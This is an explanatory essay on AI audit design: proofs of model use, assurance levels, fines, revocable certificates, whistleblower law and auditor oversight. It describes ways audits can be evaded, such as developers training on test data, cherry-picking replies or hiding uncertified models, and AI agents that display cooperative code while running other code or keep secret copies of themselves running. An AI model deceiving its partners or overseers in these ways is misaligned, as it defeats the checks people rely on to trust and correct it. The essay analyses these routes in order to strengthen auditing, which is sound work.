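### What a valid proof leaves open

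A proof that a model passed a test doesn't show that the test was sound. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a developer that sees the test data before committing to a model can produce one that passes with a valid proof but does far worse on new data. The paper recommends test data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so the developer has to commit to a model before the auditor draws the questions.

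A proof may not cover everything that determines a reply. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check how the provider chose among likely words, and accepts a reply that the provider cut short. A provider could therefore generate 20 replies, send the one that suited it best, and prove that the certified model could have written it. Sable prevents this with random numbers that the provider can't control. Song's design also commits the provider to its hidden instructions, which it could otherwise change after the audit.

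Proving that one model is in use also doesn't rule out the use of others. A developer could prove that the certified model wrote every reply it sends to customers while its own staff use an uncertified model with fewer safeguards. To find that second model, an auditor would still have to compare the amount of computation the developer declared with the amount its chips could have done.

### When two AI agents inspect each other

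The same problems arise when AI agents try to cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could change if the agents submit programs that can read each other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both agents submit it, each gets 3. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called a stable pair of programs like this a program equilibrium.

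The solution assumes that the code shown is the code that runs. An agent that displayed the cooperative program but ran a different one could defect and get 5. An honest agent that runs the cooperative program gets 3 if its partner is honest and 0 if not, while openly refusing to take part guarantees 1. It should therefore take part only if it thinks its partner has more than a one in three chance of being honest. A commitment and a proof could show that the displayed code produced a particular decision, but they wouldn't help an agent understand code that differs from its own. If the other agent is a large neural network, its parameters may be as hard to interpret as any other large model's.

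The computer engineer Wei Dai has proposed that agents could build a joint successor instead. The two agents would bargain over its program, construct it together while each watched for sabotage, and then hand over all their resources to it. Neither would have to verify that a finished system was genuine. In a simple two-player mathematical model, joint construction can support the same agreements as mutual code-reading, namely those that give each agent, on average, at least what it could guarantee itself alone (1 in the example above).

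Joint construction replaces the assumption about displayed code with others. Each agent must be able to recognize sabotage during the work, including in the chips and tools they use, and to verify that the other has given up its resources. Neither wants to hand over its resources first, but they could program the successor to serve only the agent that hands them over if the other doesn't. That safeguard fails if an agent can hide some of its resources or keep a secret copy of itself running, much as a developer can keep an uncertified model off the list it gives an auditor.

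## Levels of assurance, penalties and revocable rewards

Even with secret tests and cryptographic proofs, an auditor has to take some things on trust, such as a developer's word that it runs no other models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits largely by how much the auditor takes on trust.

### The four levels

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
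|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says about itself | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, and interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
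| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Every model, the training data, continuous monitoring, and any decision or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, and chips that auditors may take apart | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

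AAL-1 audits are feasible now. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026 and to cost perhaps $1 million or more each. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

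Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception, which requires showing that nothing important is missing. A single false statement is enough to prove deception, but ruling it out is harder because, for example, an employee can carry a model's parameters out of a data center on a USB stick and leave little trace. An AAL-3 auditor sees almost everything, but through monitoring that a determined company might compromise. At AAL-4, several teams that share no tools or staff would check the company, and others would attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues took this standard from arms control, where each side has to assume the other might cheat.

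Suppose 10 percent of developers are hiding a dangerous model. If AAL-2 audits expose 5 percent of those developers, there is still a 9.5 percent chance that a developer with a clean report is hiding one. If AAL-4 audits expose 95 percent, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent.

### When the level becomes a badge

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor. Customers who see "AAL-3" in an advertisement will probably assume the product is safer than one marked "AAL-1". A company could also advertise the level of a narrow audit without mentioning its scope.

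Auditors could game the levels too, because the definitions mostly list inputs such as time, access and interviews. An auditor could interview forty employees without asking any of them a hard question. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a danger for auditing in general. They want an audit's goals to stay fixed while its methods change, and they suggest checking its quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

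A company can't easily use a level as a badge if the level always appears with the finding and its scope. For example, it would have little reason to advertise "AAL-2: serious weaknesses in the company's internal research models". The level should also reflect the access the auditor actually received. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

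### How large a fine has to be

Suppose gaming gains a developer G if nobody detects it. With probability P somebody does, and the developer loses the gain and pays a fine, F. On average it makes (1 − P)G − PF, so gaming doesn't pay once

F > G(1 − P)/P

The table applies this to a gain of $100 million. Its two detection rates are the chances that five canaries would expose a company in an ordinary fairness audit and in one with a hidden audit set, though the higher rate is for a company assumed to be very cautious.

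| Assumption | Fine needed if P = 2% | Fine needed if P = 37% |
|---|---|---|
| The formula as it stands | $4.9 billion | $170 million |
| A detected developer keeps its gain | $5 billion | $270 million |
| Honest developers run a 1% risk of the same fine | $9.8 billion | $175 million |
| The regulator punishes only one in ten detected cases | $49.9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The third row shows why heavy fines are a poor substitute for good detection. Honesty is less attractive when honest developers can be fined by mistake. With a fine of $4.9 billion and a 1 percent error rate, an honest developer would expect to lose $49 million.

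Some developers also couldn't pay a large enough fine. A fine can deter a developer with $1 billion in assets from seeking a $100 million gain only if the chance of detection is above about 9 percent. A startup that will fail without a certificate has even less to lose. Legislators could make executives personally liable, since they can still go to prison if their company is bankrupt.

Penalties deter a developer according to the detection rate it expects, which may be lower than the real one. If a developer thinks its chance of being caught is 2 percent when the real chance is 37 percent, a fine of $170 million won't stop it. A regulator can correct this by publicizing the cases it catches.

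Regulators may also hesitate to impose a fine that could cripple a company, especially if government agencies use its models. A smaller fine that is always imposed can therefore deter more than a larger one that rarely is. If a developer would gain $100 million from a violation and the detection rate is 37 percent, a $300 million fine after every detection costs it $148 million on average, counting the lost gain, which is enough to deter it. A $3 billion fine that follows only one detection in twenty costs it $57 million on average, which is too little to deter it.

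American penalties are much smaller than the amounts in the table. Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would deter a $100 million gain only if detection were about 99 percent certain. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. At that maximum, the penalty for a single violation would take almost six months to reach $170 million and more than 13 years to reach $4.9 billion. Gaming that involves no false statement might not count as a violation. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

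### Rewards that can be withdrawn

Enormous fines are hard to impose, so changing the reward may be easier. The calculation so far assumes that the developer couldn't have earned the certificate honestly. Suppose it could, by spending $30 million on safety work, which would leave it with $70 million. At a detection rate of 37 percent, gaming brings in $63 million on average even without a fine, so the threat of losing the certificate is enough to deter it. At 2 percent, gaming brings in $98 million on average, and the fine has to exceed $1.4 billion. Making honest certification cheaper therefore reduces the fine needed.

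Dividing the reward into steps also helps deter gaming. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits at a specified level before buying AI for high-stakes fields such as health and defense. A developer with a lower-level audit could still sell to ordinary offices. If $100 million of market access comes in four equal steps, a developer gains $25 million by gaming one step. At a 37 percent detection rate, a fine of about $43 million deters this.

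A new model has no record of ordinary use, so its first certificate could be provisional, lasting perhaps six months and covering a limited number of customers. Any certificate should also expire automatically after a major change, so that the developer has to request a new audit. If certificates lasted until someone revoked them, the auditor would have to notice the change.

The FRONTIER Act includes part of this design. If a licensed verifier decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, it must send a supplemental report to the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days. But the bill requires publication only of the regular assessment reports, which can be six months apart, so customers could go on relying on a finding for months after the verifier had privately withdrawn it.

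An auditor could also suspend a certificate when a model behaves differently in use than it did in tests. Suppose a model exceeded its instructions in 1 percent of test runs. In a random sample of 2,000 comparable real tasks, the auditor would expect about 20 failures, and chance alone would rarely produce 35. If the true rate in use were 4 percent, the auditor would expect about 80. The certificate could state in advance that 35 failures will suspend it. The auditor then wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to cheat, a requirement that defeated most of the English claims against carmakers.

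Users' complaints can help auditors decide where to sample. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their later inspection results. They add that some groups complain less than others, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Protection in court needs the most careful design. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. A safer shield would cover only risks that the developer had fully disclosed to its auditor, and would lapse if the developer had concealed anything material. The penalty for concealment would then be greatest when it had contributed to serious harm. Lawyers for the injured people would also have a strong reason to look for concealment, even if the regulator preferred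 not to.

### Records and whistleblowers

Those lawyers would need records. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to keep its unredacted compliance audit for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. The largest developers and their verifiers would have to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. These duties don't clearly cover tests that a developer ran but never disclosed. A stronger rule would require the developer to keep the logs of every safety test, including failed runs, along with the version of the model it tested. The developer could also deposit a cryptographic commitment to its logs with an outside body each day, so that it couldn't edit them later without detection.

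Employees often know things that aren't in the logs. If ten people know about a scheme and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If an audit alone would detect the scheme only 2 percent of the time, adding the chance of a report reduces the fine needed to deter a $100 million gain from $4.9 billion to about $142 million. But the ten may not decide independently, and if they all fear the same employer, the chance that anyone reports is lower.

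California's frontier AI law has protected some of these people since the start of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports that the law requires certain companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and bars confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. But Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the protected employees as those involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response. An engineer who trained a model on an auditor's questions and wanted to report it might not qualify.

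The state's general whistleblower law covers all kinds of workers, but only if they report a violation of a law or regulation. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important gap, because it leaves out people who disclose serious risks when no law has been broken. Much certification gaming also breaks no law or regulation, so the law wouldn't cover workers who report it.

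A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by also protecting employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or the country, even if no law has been broken, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. Employees would need only a reasonable belief, according to AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could still leave out evaluators who test frontier models under contract, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws. Contracted evaluators may be the first outsiders to see that a company has tampered with a test.

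The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no protection against retaliation. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for people who reveal unaccounted-for computing or stolen models. A bounty could tempt someone to invent an accusation, so the agency should pay only when records or an inspection confirm the report.

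### Auditing the auditors

Someone also has to catch auditors who skip necessary work. American accounting firms used to review one another's work. The energy company Enron overstated its profits while paying the same firm for auditing and consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board sets standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

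The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of all companies listed in the United States, including foreign ones, but some governments have prohibited this. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* uses these prohibitions to test whether inspections work. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

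*The Effect of National Inspection Regimes on Audit Quality* (2017) finds, over 20 years of data, that audits improved when countries set up oversight bodies, mainly in countries that did so early. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* finds that the board's reports distinguish good auditors from poor ones, but finds no evidence that the profession's own peer reviews did. This is a reason to be cautious about Elon Musk's September proposal that AI companies test one another's models.

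These studies measure audit quality indirectly, through signs such as the number of warnings, but a nervous auditor may issue more warnings without being more accurate. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports auditors' complaint that the faults inspectors find are often just differences in professional judgment. This problem would be worse in AI, where experts agree on much less than accountants do.

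Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department license verifiers. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

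Fathom supports the bill because the bill would make competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are rare, so the threat of losing a license, like the threat to a reputation, needs to be backed by random rechecks. The bill lets the department order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings but doesn't require it to do so routinely. The exception for verifiers whose advice was ignored also gives them a reason to recommend every fix they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to pick out.

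The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues see a reason for some protection, because auditors have far less money than developers and might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They want that protection to depend on auditors following good practice, and they don't want it to create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

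### The costs of strict auditing

A $1 million audit is a serious expense for a company with $10 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by requiring compliance audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier would apply only above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. For a developer at the lower threshold, a $1 million audit would equal 0.1 percent of its three-year spending on AI. But a smaller developer could release an equally dangerous model without an audit.

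Rules can still favor incumbents if customers demand certificates that the law doesn't require. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than their challengers, which is a reason to scale fees to a company's size, not to reject the rules. Credible audits may also help smaller companies. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* finds that non-US companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets after the PCAOB inspected their auditors, and that the effect was larger for companies short of money. An AI startup with little reputation might benefit in the same way.

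Deeper access also creates a security risk, because each auditor who can reach a model's parameters is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Developers can divide sensitive material among several auditors, but a lead auditor then has to notice dangers that appear only when the pieces are combined. The auditor's tests can also run inside secure hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose narrowly tailored security rules, provided the verifier's report describes any material limits on access.

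Brundage and colleagues partly agree with the argument that even a weak audit is better than none. They concede that an AAL-1 audit wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but consider it meaningful evidence compared with a company's own assessment. Whether a weak audit helps on balance depends on how people respond to it. If it leads a developer to fix a fifth of a product's serious flaws, harm falls by 20 percent as long as people use the product as before. But if the certificate persuades them to use it 50 percent more in risky settings, harm rises by 20 percent overall. In this example, the audit does more harm than good once risky use grows by more than 25 percent.

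Companies can also misuse a sound test. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups using a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected photographs of faces.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, who argues that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. Bogen wants developers to be required to fix the deficiencies testers find, so that evaluation doesn't become "a checkbox exercise". Until developers have that duty, a weak audit is safest when it is plainly labeled and earns them very little.
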